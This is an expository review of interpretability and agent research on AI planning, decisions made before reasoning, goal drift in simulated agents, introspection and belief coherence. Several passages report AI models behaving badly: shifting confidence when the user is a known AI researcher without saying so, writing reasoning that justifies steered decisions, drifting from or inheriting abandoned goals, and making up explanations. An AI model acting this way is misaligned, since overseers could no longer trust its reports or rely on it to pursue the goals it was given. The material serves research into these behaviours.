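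The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer things that the model under study never did. Probes on Othello-GPT raised the same worry, but it is more serious here because a linear probe can infer much less. However, researchers don't ask the verbalizer leading questions, such as whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, which would suggest the answer.

Flagging 20% of responses doesn't mean that the model was 20% confident it was in a test. The measure also missed some suspicions that the model had stated openly. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so checking every token of a long conversation is impractical. The Russian case is more convincing than most because the training data independently confirmed it.

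### User models that outlast a conversation

Personalised agents, which serve the same person across many tasks, keep information about that person after a conversation ends. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, distinguish an agent's memory, which preserves this information, from its user model, the part that guides a decision. A stored preference that the agent never retrieves is part of its memory but not its user model. The user model may be a readable profile, a set of structured attributes or an embedding (a vector that only the system can interpret). The term "user model" is broader here because it can include information stored outside the language model. An error in the user model can affect every later task, and a user can't easily spot one in an embedding.

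A few stored facts about the user can affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. The coding agent Claude Code puts the user's email address in the model's context and can keep facts about the user in memory files. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested Claude Code with 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers and ordinary members of the public. When the user was a well-known researcher, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. In a simpler setup without Claude Code, 22 of 24 models from six families reported lower confidence when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than when the user was an ordinary person.

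These effects are small and would be hard to notice from the models' reasoning. In the main experiments, the Claude models mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials.

Many systems replace a user's original messages with a compact profile, partly to protect privacy. Li and colleagues found that outsiders can still use an agent's choices to infer what it has retained about the user. For example, if the agent keeps choosing vegetarian restaurants when nobody has mentioned diet, a person dealing with it can guess that the user is vegetarian.

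## Do models form plans and decisions before they act?

An agent that believes its user is vegetarian may book a vegetarian restaurant, but the booking doesn't show when the agent chose the restaurant. A language model produces one token at a time, so it could choose the restaurant before it starts its reply or only when it has to write the name. Researchers investigate this by looking for signs of later words and actions in the model's earlier activations.

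### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Rhyming couplets are a good test of planning because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line and make sense. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise such a line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. The researchers expected the model to improvise.

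To trace how Haiku arrived at "rabbit", they built a second model that approximates its computations with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Working backwards from "rabbit", they found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line began. They then suppressed these features in Haiku itself and amplified one for "green" that came from another poem. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

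Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan, or the second model used to study it may lack the right features. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are drawn from those successes.

### What counts as planning

A model might store a likely last word at the line break without using it to choose the words in between. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a stricter definition of planning, which requires an early feature to pass two tests.

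The first test is whether the feature represents the later token. They multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, a technique called the logit lens. The later token must rank near the top. The second test is causal. They subtract the feature from the residual stream at an early token,

*h*′ = *h* − α*d*

where *d* is the feature's direction and α sets the strength, and let the model continue. The next token must change, at least one token on the way to the target must change, and the target must disappear from the output. If a feature affects the target only when they subtract it immediately beforehand, they classify the case as improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the target already appears in the prompt, because the feature may only refer back to it.

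In one of their examples, Gemma-2-2B had to write code that sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which Python numbers as 1. A feature promoting "1" was active when the model wrote the name of the sorting function, 11 tokens before it wrote the "1". With the feature suppressed, the model closed the bracket where it would otherwise have written a comma to introduce the instruction about which item to sort by. It never wrote the "1", and the program failed its test.

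In a less convincing example, the model had to compute tetrahedral numbers using the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. The method traced the plan for the "2" back to a feature in the first layer at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. The model is very unlikely to have worked out a formula by then, so the feature may affect the output for some other reason.

Haiku's couplet seems to meet the definition. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. Gemma-2-2B completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no feature that passed both tests. Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last word. On the coding problems, Gemma switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. A good rhyme or a working program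 is therefore not enough to show that a model planned it.

### How far ahead models plan

Models show little sign of planning far ahead when they write ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict the token a model would write several steps later. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline based only on token frequency. This doesn't rule out vaguer plans, such as a topic for the next paragraph, because the probes were trained to predict only exact tokens.

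In couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes on ordinary text predicted tokens that far ahead. The signal was generally stronger in larger models of all three families tested (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3).

To test whether the models used this signal, Ma and Rui copied in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. When they did this at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completed lines switched to the new rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did. Those two models switched only when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. They seem to retrieve the rhyme from that word when completing the poem, much as the lookback mechanism retrieves a character's drink.

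Around layer 30 of Gemma-3-27B, a few attention heads move information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui reproduced about 90% of the effect by altering the output of five heads. But they measured only whether the line ended in the new rhyme, so the result doesn't show that Gemma had chosen a particular word or was constructing the line to end with it.

An agent's plan may consist of actions instead of words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate grids with walls, with the whole map in the prompt. They trained a decoder to predict the agent's first ten moves, all at once, from activations recorded before or after the agent reasoned in writing.

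| What the decoder had to get right | Best result | When the activations were recorded | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 66.5% | After reasoning | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | Before reasoning | 0.1% |

The second result is less accurate than the first but is about 75 times chance, compared with less than three times for the first. Chance is a weak baseline, though, because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares. Before reasoning, the decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time. If it were equally accurate on every move and the moves were unrelated, it would get all five right about 1.2% of the time. The activations may contain a rough route or just a general direction.

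Reasoning made the next move easier to decode, but it made the longer sequences and the map harder to decode. Accuracy for the map fell from 75% to 60%. The model may need less of the map once it has worked out what to do next.

Arghal and colleagues also compared the agent's moves with the map they had decoded. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Some errors may therefore come from mistaken beliefs about the grid, even if the agent was heading for the right goal. But this evidence is correlational. The researchers could change the agent's moves only by altering activations in every layer at once, so they couldn't show that the decoded plans guided its behaviour.

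### Deciding before reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. People who read this reasoning to check on a model usually assume that it helped produce the decision. But if the model decided before it wrote the reasoning, the reasoning may only justify the choice.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, such as a search engine, or respond without one. The probes used the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first word of reasoning. They achieved an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on the two benchmarks tested. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case with a tool call than to a random case without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes' early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning more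 than 80% of the time.

The researchers then steered the models towards or away from a tool call, using the difference between the average activations for the two decisions. They report that this reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, though the weakest steering sometimes reversed fewer. These are the results for the strongest steering, with reasoning switched on:

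| Model and benchmark | Tool call dropped | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along a direction for an unrelated true-or-false decision reversed none of the decisions. When steering did change a decision, the model's reasoning often supported the new choice. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play music. When steered, it wrote that the tool was for volume, then that the right response was to set the volume to 100.

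This shows that a model can produce reasons for a decision that an experimenter pushed it into, but it is weaker evidence that models normally decide before they reason. The researchers kept steering while the model reasoned, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model's state before it began reasoning. A probe could also predict the decision from the prompt before the model makes it. Some prompts offer no suitable tool, for example, and the probe may detect that.

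Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, checked for this by comparing their probe with a classifier that used only the text. Their model, Qwen3-8B, read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, the probe had an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the classifier's 0.631. After the model reasoned, the probe scored 0.976. In a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 before any output, while the text-only classifier scored 0.621.

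The probe's high score after reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the decision, because the probe may be picking up what the model has already written. But the original model also behaved differently when it reasoned first. It spoke in 23% of the cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 99% without reasoning. Keeping the first half of its reasoning also moved its decisions closer to those it made with the full reasoning than neutral filler text did. This effect was modest, but it suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered.

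### The final answer or the next one mentioned?

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe used partway through the reasoning could also mistake the answer a model is about to mention for the one it has chosen. A model weighing several answers names them as it goes, and its activations must contain each name just before the model writes it.

To separate the two, they looked at moments when Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle and had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes on the same activations. One predicted the next candidate with 96.6% accuracy (chance was 23.4%), while the other predicted the final answer with only 22.1% accuracy (chance was 18.6%). The final answer became easy to decode only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens earlier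 to 86% one token earlier.

Han and colleagues also tried this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, using multiple-choice questions. The accuracies followed a similar pattern, with 79% for the next option and 30% for the final one, but a control failed. A probe trained on shuffled labels for the next option was right 43% of the time, when it should have been right about a third of the time. The model tended to discuss the options in order, so a probe could partly guess which came next. They therefore don't count this result as evidence that their finding extends to reasoning models.

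A later test on Qwen3-8B found the opposite. Probes beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer and by 23 when predicting the next option. They could predict the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice and not just the correct answer.

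Han and colleagues changed the task, the probe and the positions as well as the model, so they can't tell what reversed the result. Mendi and Bent also used Qwen3-8B but found little sign of a decision before the model reasoned. Perhaps a model settles quickly on a familiar exam question but needs its reasoning to judge whether to interrupt a conversation. If so, whether a model decides before it reasons depends on the task, and researchers have to check each one.

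The objection doesn't apply in the same way to the tool-use probes, because they read activations before the reasoning begins, when the next words are usually something like "The user said" rather than the name of a choice.

### Concepts held ready for use

Both the logit lens and the probes are limited as tools for finding plans. The logit lens decodes early layers as if they represented words in the same way as the last layer, and a probe can find only what researchers trained it to find. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Sutradhar and Roger used this kind of lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" after an implanted claim.

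The J-lens starts from a simple question: if an activation changed slightly, which words would become more likely, now or later in the text? For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token *t* affects the final layer at the same token or a later one. The average runs over many tokens in 1,000 texts. It filters out effects peculiar to one context and keeps what the activation generally disposes the model to write. To read an activation *h*, they compute

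lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*))

where *W* is the same matrix as in the logit lens, norm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. Setting *J*_ℓ to leave *h* unchanged gives the logit lens.

The list can include words the model is not about to write. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list in several layers. In another test, the researchers told the model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and then added the vector for "lightning". The model used the word only when it reported what it had detected.

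Other experiments replaced one concept with another. When the model had to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. Replacing the "soccer" vector with the one for "rugby" changed the answer to rugby. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but "spider" appeared in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this, the replacement produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

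The vectors the lens identifies make up only a small part of what the model represents. After a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the lens made the model say the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish. It seems to use the concepts in the lens to report or reason about something, and to rely on other representations for routine writing.

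This resembles global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness in which many separate brain processes can use information once it enters a shared workspace. The paper compares how the two function and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

The lens also provides some of the best evidence of planning. Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". Changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it, as the stricter definition requires.

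Another example is closer to a decision about what to do. The model had to choose A or B after learning that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the two sets of vectors reversed the model's choice in both versions.

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which includes a partial reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, finds these two examples persuasive but expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that the model isn't using. The lens covers only concepts with single-token names, and its list doesn't show how those concepts relate to each other. Chalmers gives the example of a list containing "kill" and "humans". Similarly, a list containing "switch" doesn't show whether switching is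 a plan, a possibility or something to avoid. The researchers could find out only by changing the vectors and watching what the model did.

### Intention or self-prediction

Representing words that are likely to come later helps a model predict text, whoever writes it. So "fight" at the start of the line could be a word the model has chosen or its forecast of how the line will end. The exchange with "light" doesn't settle which, because if the model expects a line to end in "light", "morning" becomes a likely word earlier in the line, even if someone else is writing it.

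A useful experiment would have a model complete a couplet itself, then predict how a user will complete one. If the same representation appears at the line break in both cases and affects the following words in the same way, there is no need to call it an intention.

Cohen and Levesque's idea of commitment suggests a second test, in which experimenters leave the planned word alone and change the words leading up to it. Suppose a model has settled on ending a line with "rabbit", and an experimenter starts the line with "His hunger was now a familiar". If the model was only forecasting the last word, it should switch to "habit", which fits the new words better, but if it intended to use "rabbit", it should find another way to end the line with that word. Haiku had features for both words active at the line break, which looks more like considering two options than having chosen one.

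A test of whether a model persists with a decision must also use a task with more than one acceptable answer. Han and colleagues replaced activations in Qwen3.5-4B as it solved puzzles, and in 70% of cases the model named a different candidate next. Its final answer almost never changed, but each puzzle had only one right answer, so the model could have worked it out again instead of keeping to an earlier decision.

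Choosing a sport avoids this problem. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers replaced "soccer" with "rugby" at every token, so they didn't test whether the new choice would last once they stopped intervening. They could make the replacement once, give the model an unrelated task, and then ask which sport it had chosen. A model that was choosing afresh would probably go back to soccer, whereas one that had committed to rugby should still name it.

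## Do models keep to a goal and know what they intended

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it started with. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report* by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund called Apex Capital. The system prompt tells the agent to maximise profits or, in another version, to minimise carbon emissions. Each quarter the agent receives a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and it has tools for looking up emissions and trading. No stock serves both goals, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is following.

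The agent then receives emails and news articles that favor the other goal but never instruct it to change. All four models tested, from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families, drifted to some degree. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is complete drift. A more insistent prompt reduced the drift considerably. Drift also correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns already in the context.

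### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini and seven newer configurations: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning. They scored drift in each quarter as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

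An agent with $8 million of a $10 million budget in high-growth stocks and $2 million in low-emission ones would score 0.2. The score depends only on the current quarter, so an agent that drifts can later return to zero.

In the main experiment the goal was profit, and the pressure came from messages such as a report of heavy metals in the groundwater near the fund's facilities. GPT-4o-mini drifted from that goal. In one quarter it wrote that Chevron had the highest expected growth and mentioned the criticism of the company, but bought a wind-turbine maker. The seven newer configurations showed practically no drift over 30 quarters.

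The researchers then had each newer model take over for ten quarters after a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. The goal in the system prompt was still to maximise profits. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini, which had both resisted the emails, continued the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

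Two more experiments tested what might explain the difference. In one, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt so that the goal was to cut emissions. In the other, the system prompt asked for profit and a user message straight afterwards asked for low emissions. Three of the models show how little the results had in common:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) |
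|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and news against the goal | Kept the goal | Kept the goal | Kept the goal |
| Taking over from GPT-4o-mini | Returned to the goal | Drifted | Drifted |
| System prompt rewritten with the opposite goal | Switched | Did not switch | Switched |
| User message contradicts the system prompt | Followed the system prompt | Mostly followed the system prompt | Mostly followed the user |

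In both of its failures, Qwen kept doing what the transcript showed it doing. After the takeover it abandoned the goal in its system prompt, and after the rewrite it stuck to a goal the prompt no longer contained. Its steadiness under pressure may have had the same cause, since a model that has bought high-growth stocks for 20 quarters has a long pattern to continue. If so, 30 quarters without drift are weak evidence of commitment. This explanation fits Gemini less well, because Gemini switched goals when the system prompt changed.

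Models sometimes identified the goal correctly but didn't carry it out. In a version of the simulation where models had to cut emissions first and then switch to profit, most of the newer models identified when to switch. Several then put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they already held. Qwen called two of these "prime candidates for sale" but didn't sell them, on the grounds that it hadn't been told to. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after a 32-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

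Some apparent drift is a reasonable reading of a vague prompt. GPT-5-mini didn't fully recover after a takeover until the researchers added a sentence saying that the whole budget, including existing investments, should serve the goal.

The effect also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent sorts an emergency-room queue and must put insured patients first, while messages report the deaths of patients who waited. Only Qwen kept a notable amount of drift after taking over from a drifted GPT-4o-mini. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The models may also have had their own preferences about the two goals, and in this case many people would prefer an agent that drifted.

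The takeover result for the fund comes from a single GPT-4o-mini run, which each model continued ten times. It shows that a model that resists persuasion can still follow a bad example, but it doesn't show how often agents inherit drift in practice.

### Drift that levels off

If each small departure from a goal makes the next one more likely, drift should keep growing as a conversation gets longer. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off instead. They studied models playing customers in τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline conversations in which each customer has a definite goal, such as changing a flight. At each turn they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for its next words and those of GPT-4.1, which served as an example of a customer that keeps to the goal. They describe the divergence *D*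 at turn *t* with the equation

*D*(*t* + 1) = *D*(*t*) + *g*(*D*(*t*)) + *η*(*t*) − *δ*(*t*)

where *g* is the systematic change from one turn to the next, *η* is random variation and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. If *g* is positive when the divergence is low and negative when it is high, the divergence settles around a fixed level.

They estimated that level by fitting a straight line, *a* + *bD*, to the change between turns. The average change is zero when *D* = −*a*/*b*, which is 20.4 for the invented values *a* = 10.2 and *b* = −0.5. With these values, a conversation at 30 would fall by an average of 4.8 at the next turn, and one at 10 would rise by an average of 5.2.

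For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated level of divergence was 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the goal on a five-point scale, and reminders raised these ratings by 0.2 to 0.6 points across the models tested. In some cases the divergence began to rise again after a reminder.

This is encouraging, but the conversations lasted only about ten turns, and an agent may work for hundreds. The divergence was already substantial in the early turns, so much of it may be a constant difference in how two models write. Random variation can also produce a negative *b* even if nothing pulls the model back to its goal, just as it can lower the Martingale Score.

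Using GPT-4.1 as the standard creates another problem, because it receives the same conversation as the model under test. If the conversation makes both models drift from the goal in the same way, the divergence between them stays low.

Drift can level off and still be inherited, since it can level off far from the goal. In the stock simulation, the score can't go above 1 anyway. The findings conflict over what happens after a bad start, because a model with only one level to settle at should return there whatever transcript it takes over. GPT-5.1 behaved that way, but Qwen moved further from the goal. Perhaps Qwen has two levels, one near the goal and one far from it, and the transcript determines which one it approaches. Researchers could test this by starting the same model from transcripts with different amounts of drift and running it for much longer than ten quarters.

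Reminders might also help after a takeover. The drifting models had the goal in their system prompt the whole time, but it came before the misleading transcript. A reminder would repeat it after the transcript.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

When a model takes over another agent's transcript, that agent's trades are presented as the model's own. To notice that they aren't, the model would need some access to what it had intended, apart from what the text shows. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models have this access by inserting words they had not produced into their responses.

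In one experiment, a model reads a sentence and must reply with the word that comes to mind. The experimenter writes the reply for it, for example "bread", and then asks whether it meant to say that or said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually answers that it was an accident. That isn't evidence of introspection, because anyone reading the conversation could see that "bread" was an odd reply.

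In a second version, the experimenter added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the forced reply. This vector was the model's activations when asked about bread, minus the average for other words. Opus could then accept the word as its own and make up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The model was less likely to deny that it had meant the forced word when the vector matched it, provided that Lindsey added the vector slightly over halfway through the layers. Adding a vector for an unrelated word did not have this effect, nor did adding the matching vector only after the reply, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word.

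The timing suggests that the model's answer depended on its earlier activations, and that it didn't just reread the conversation and judge whether the word was likely. But those activations may not have represented an intention. Adding "bread" may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make the reply look reasonable. Lindsey grants that the model could be consulting anything from the raw text to a late prediction of its own output. Experiments that changed a planned rhyme give stronger evidence of planning, but nobody asked the model in those experiments what it had planned.

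The experiment also shows how easily the check can fail. Opus had not chosen "bread" in either version, so "accident" was the right answer both times, and the explanation it gave in the second version was made up.

### Introspection or a sense that something is wrong

Most of the later debate concerns another of Lindsey's experiments, which asked models to detect a planted thought, as the "lightning" test described earlier did. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and there were no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted concept. Injecting the same vectors didn't make the model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, later than in the experiment with forced words, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms. A model that can detect a planted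 thought may therefore be no better at recognising its own intentions.

Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports a result that "looked a lot like introspection", but notes that researchers disagree about what introspection is, even in humans. Some connect it closely with consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

Song, Lederman and colleagues propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation. They had models reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but still fail this one.

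Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that the model must represent its state as its own, and not merely react to it. They found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulations of the text they were reading. A model that notices a planted thought may therefore only be detecting that something is unusual, without being able to identify what. Lindsey had suggested a similar mechanism.

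There is also evidence that models can detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that a concept had been injected, although the logit lens showed signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. When the prompt accurately explained how introspection could work in such a model, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model's identification of the nine concepts also improved, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information, but perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits. The model could therefore partly identify the injected concepts, but was far from naming them reliably.

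*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this research and reruns existing experiments on a wide range of models. Models may deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves, regardless of what they can detect, so a "no" is hard to interpret. Shiller also tested other explanations for the positive results and found that they could account for much of what looks like introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other factors generally weaken the case for introspection but don't settle it.

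The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that outsiders can't examine directly. Shiller argues that because similar behaviour in open models has other explanations, researchers with special access should have to show that their models are different. That seems right, particularly for the forced-word experiment, where the effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

### Trusting an agent's account of its plan

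If someone asked Qwen, after it had taken over the fund, why it holds so many low-emission stocks, it could give as its own the reasons GPT-4o-mini left in the transcript. In one run it referred to "our commitment to sustainability and renewable energy", though its instructions were to ignore emissions. Such an explanation can be sincere, in the sense that it matches how the agent is now acting, and still be wrong about the goal the agent was supposed to pursue.

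An agent can also describe its goal accurately without acting on it. Questions about goals would not have exposed the agents that correctly said they were now maximising profits but kept their old stocks. Their holdings were better evidence of what they were doing.

An agent's account of its plan is more useful before it acts than afterwards. If it says before trading that it will sell all its low-emission stocks, anyone can check whether it does, whereas a later explanation can fit whatever happened. Checking is easier if the plan is stored where later messages can't change it. It also makes sense to limit what one agent passes to the next. A successor that receives the goal and the current holdings, but not the old transcript, has fewer bad examples to copy, though it still has to sell the holdings that don't fit the goal.

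## The case that scale is enough

GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal while running the simulated investment fund, but seven newer configurations practically never did under the same pressure. Smolin and Wilder also found that a single degree of belief predicts behaviour better in more capable models. Perhaps unreliable beliefs are only a weakness of small or poorly trained transformers, and greater scale and better training will fix it without changes to the architecture.

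### Why training might make beliefs coherent

Incoherence makes a forecaster less accurate. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, and we penalise each forecast by its squared error. The total penalty is 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 if the event happens and 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 if it doesn't. Lowering both probabilities by 0.05 makes them add up to 1, as coherence requires, and reduces the penalty in both cases, to 0.405 and 0.605 respectively.

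Training that rewards accurate predictions should therefore push models towards coherence, but the push gets weaker as they improve. If the two probabilities add up to 1 + *g*, the avoidable penalty is *g*²/2. A gap of 10 percentage points adds a penalty of 0.005, and a gap of one point adds a hundredth of that. Scale may remove large contradictions long before it removes small ones.

A similar argument applies to agents. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The intuition is that good choices reveal beliefs. If a robot nearly always picks the better of two routes, one of which crosses a bridge that may be closed, its choices across many goals reveal its estimate of how likely the bridge is to be open. The proof assumes that the agent never acts at random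 and can observe its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and extends the result to less general agents.

Both proofs assume an agent that already succeeds, so they don't show that enlarging a transformer will produce one. Studies of scaling trends report that some kinds of consistency improve with model size, but they don't claim that scale is sufficient. That stronger claim is an extrapolation from their results.

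### Do larger models follow Bayes' rule more closely?

The most direct evidence comes from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, which used the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to compare models of different sizes. Here the correct update is the one implied by the model's own probabilities for the evidence. In one example, the text is about literature and ends with "My favourite author is". The researchers compared the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words, before and after adding that the speaker prefers reading social observers. Separately, they measured how probable the words "social observers" were when the text had already named each author. By Bayes' rule,

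change in ln(odds of Austen over Shakespeare) = ln[*P*(evidence | Austen) / *P*(evidence | Shakespeare)]

The coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 such comparisons.

The researchers tested five families of models that had not yet had any chat training. The coefficient rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a correlation of 0.91. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family. The slope measures how far the models moved relative to how far they should have:

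| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

Every model in the table moved less than half as far as its own probabilities required. The researchers suspect that this is partly because the evidence phrases were much less probable than the names. If the slope kept rising at the rate between the two Qwen models, it would reach 1 at roughly 100 trillion parameters. Two points are too few for a forecast, and the researchers warn against extrapolating beyond the sizes they tested. Still, a model can evidently remain far from the rule even when the trend with scale is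 clear.

The result also depends on the measure. In 2023 Lukas Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did better on other consistency checks. They measured the size of the errors, which can penalise a model for more confident predictions, and the errors may not shrink even when a correlation rises.

### Steadier answers under rewording

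*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote questions from four benchmarks, and automatic checks discarded rewrites that changed the meaning. People who judged about 1,250 pairs of original and rewritten questions agreed with these checks at least 92% of the time. The models answered without randomness, so a change in the answer had to come from the wording.

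The main measure is the mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across the rewordings. Averaging the four benchmarks gives these rates for the six Qwen 3 models:

| Parameters | Mismatch without long reasoning | Mismatch with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 18% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 17% | 10% |
| 4 billion | 13% | 9% |
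| 8 billion | 11% | 8% |
| 14 billion | 9% | 9% |
| 32 billion | 10% | 9% |

Without reasoning, the rate fell by almost half from the smallest model to the largest. With reasoning, nearly all of the improvement came by 4 billion parameters, and a model eight times larger was barely better.

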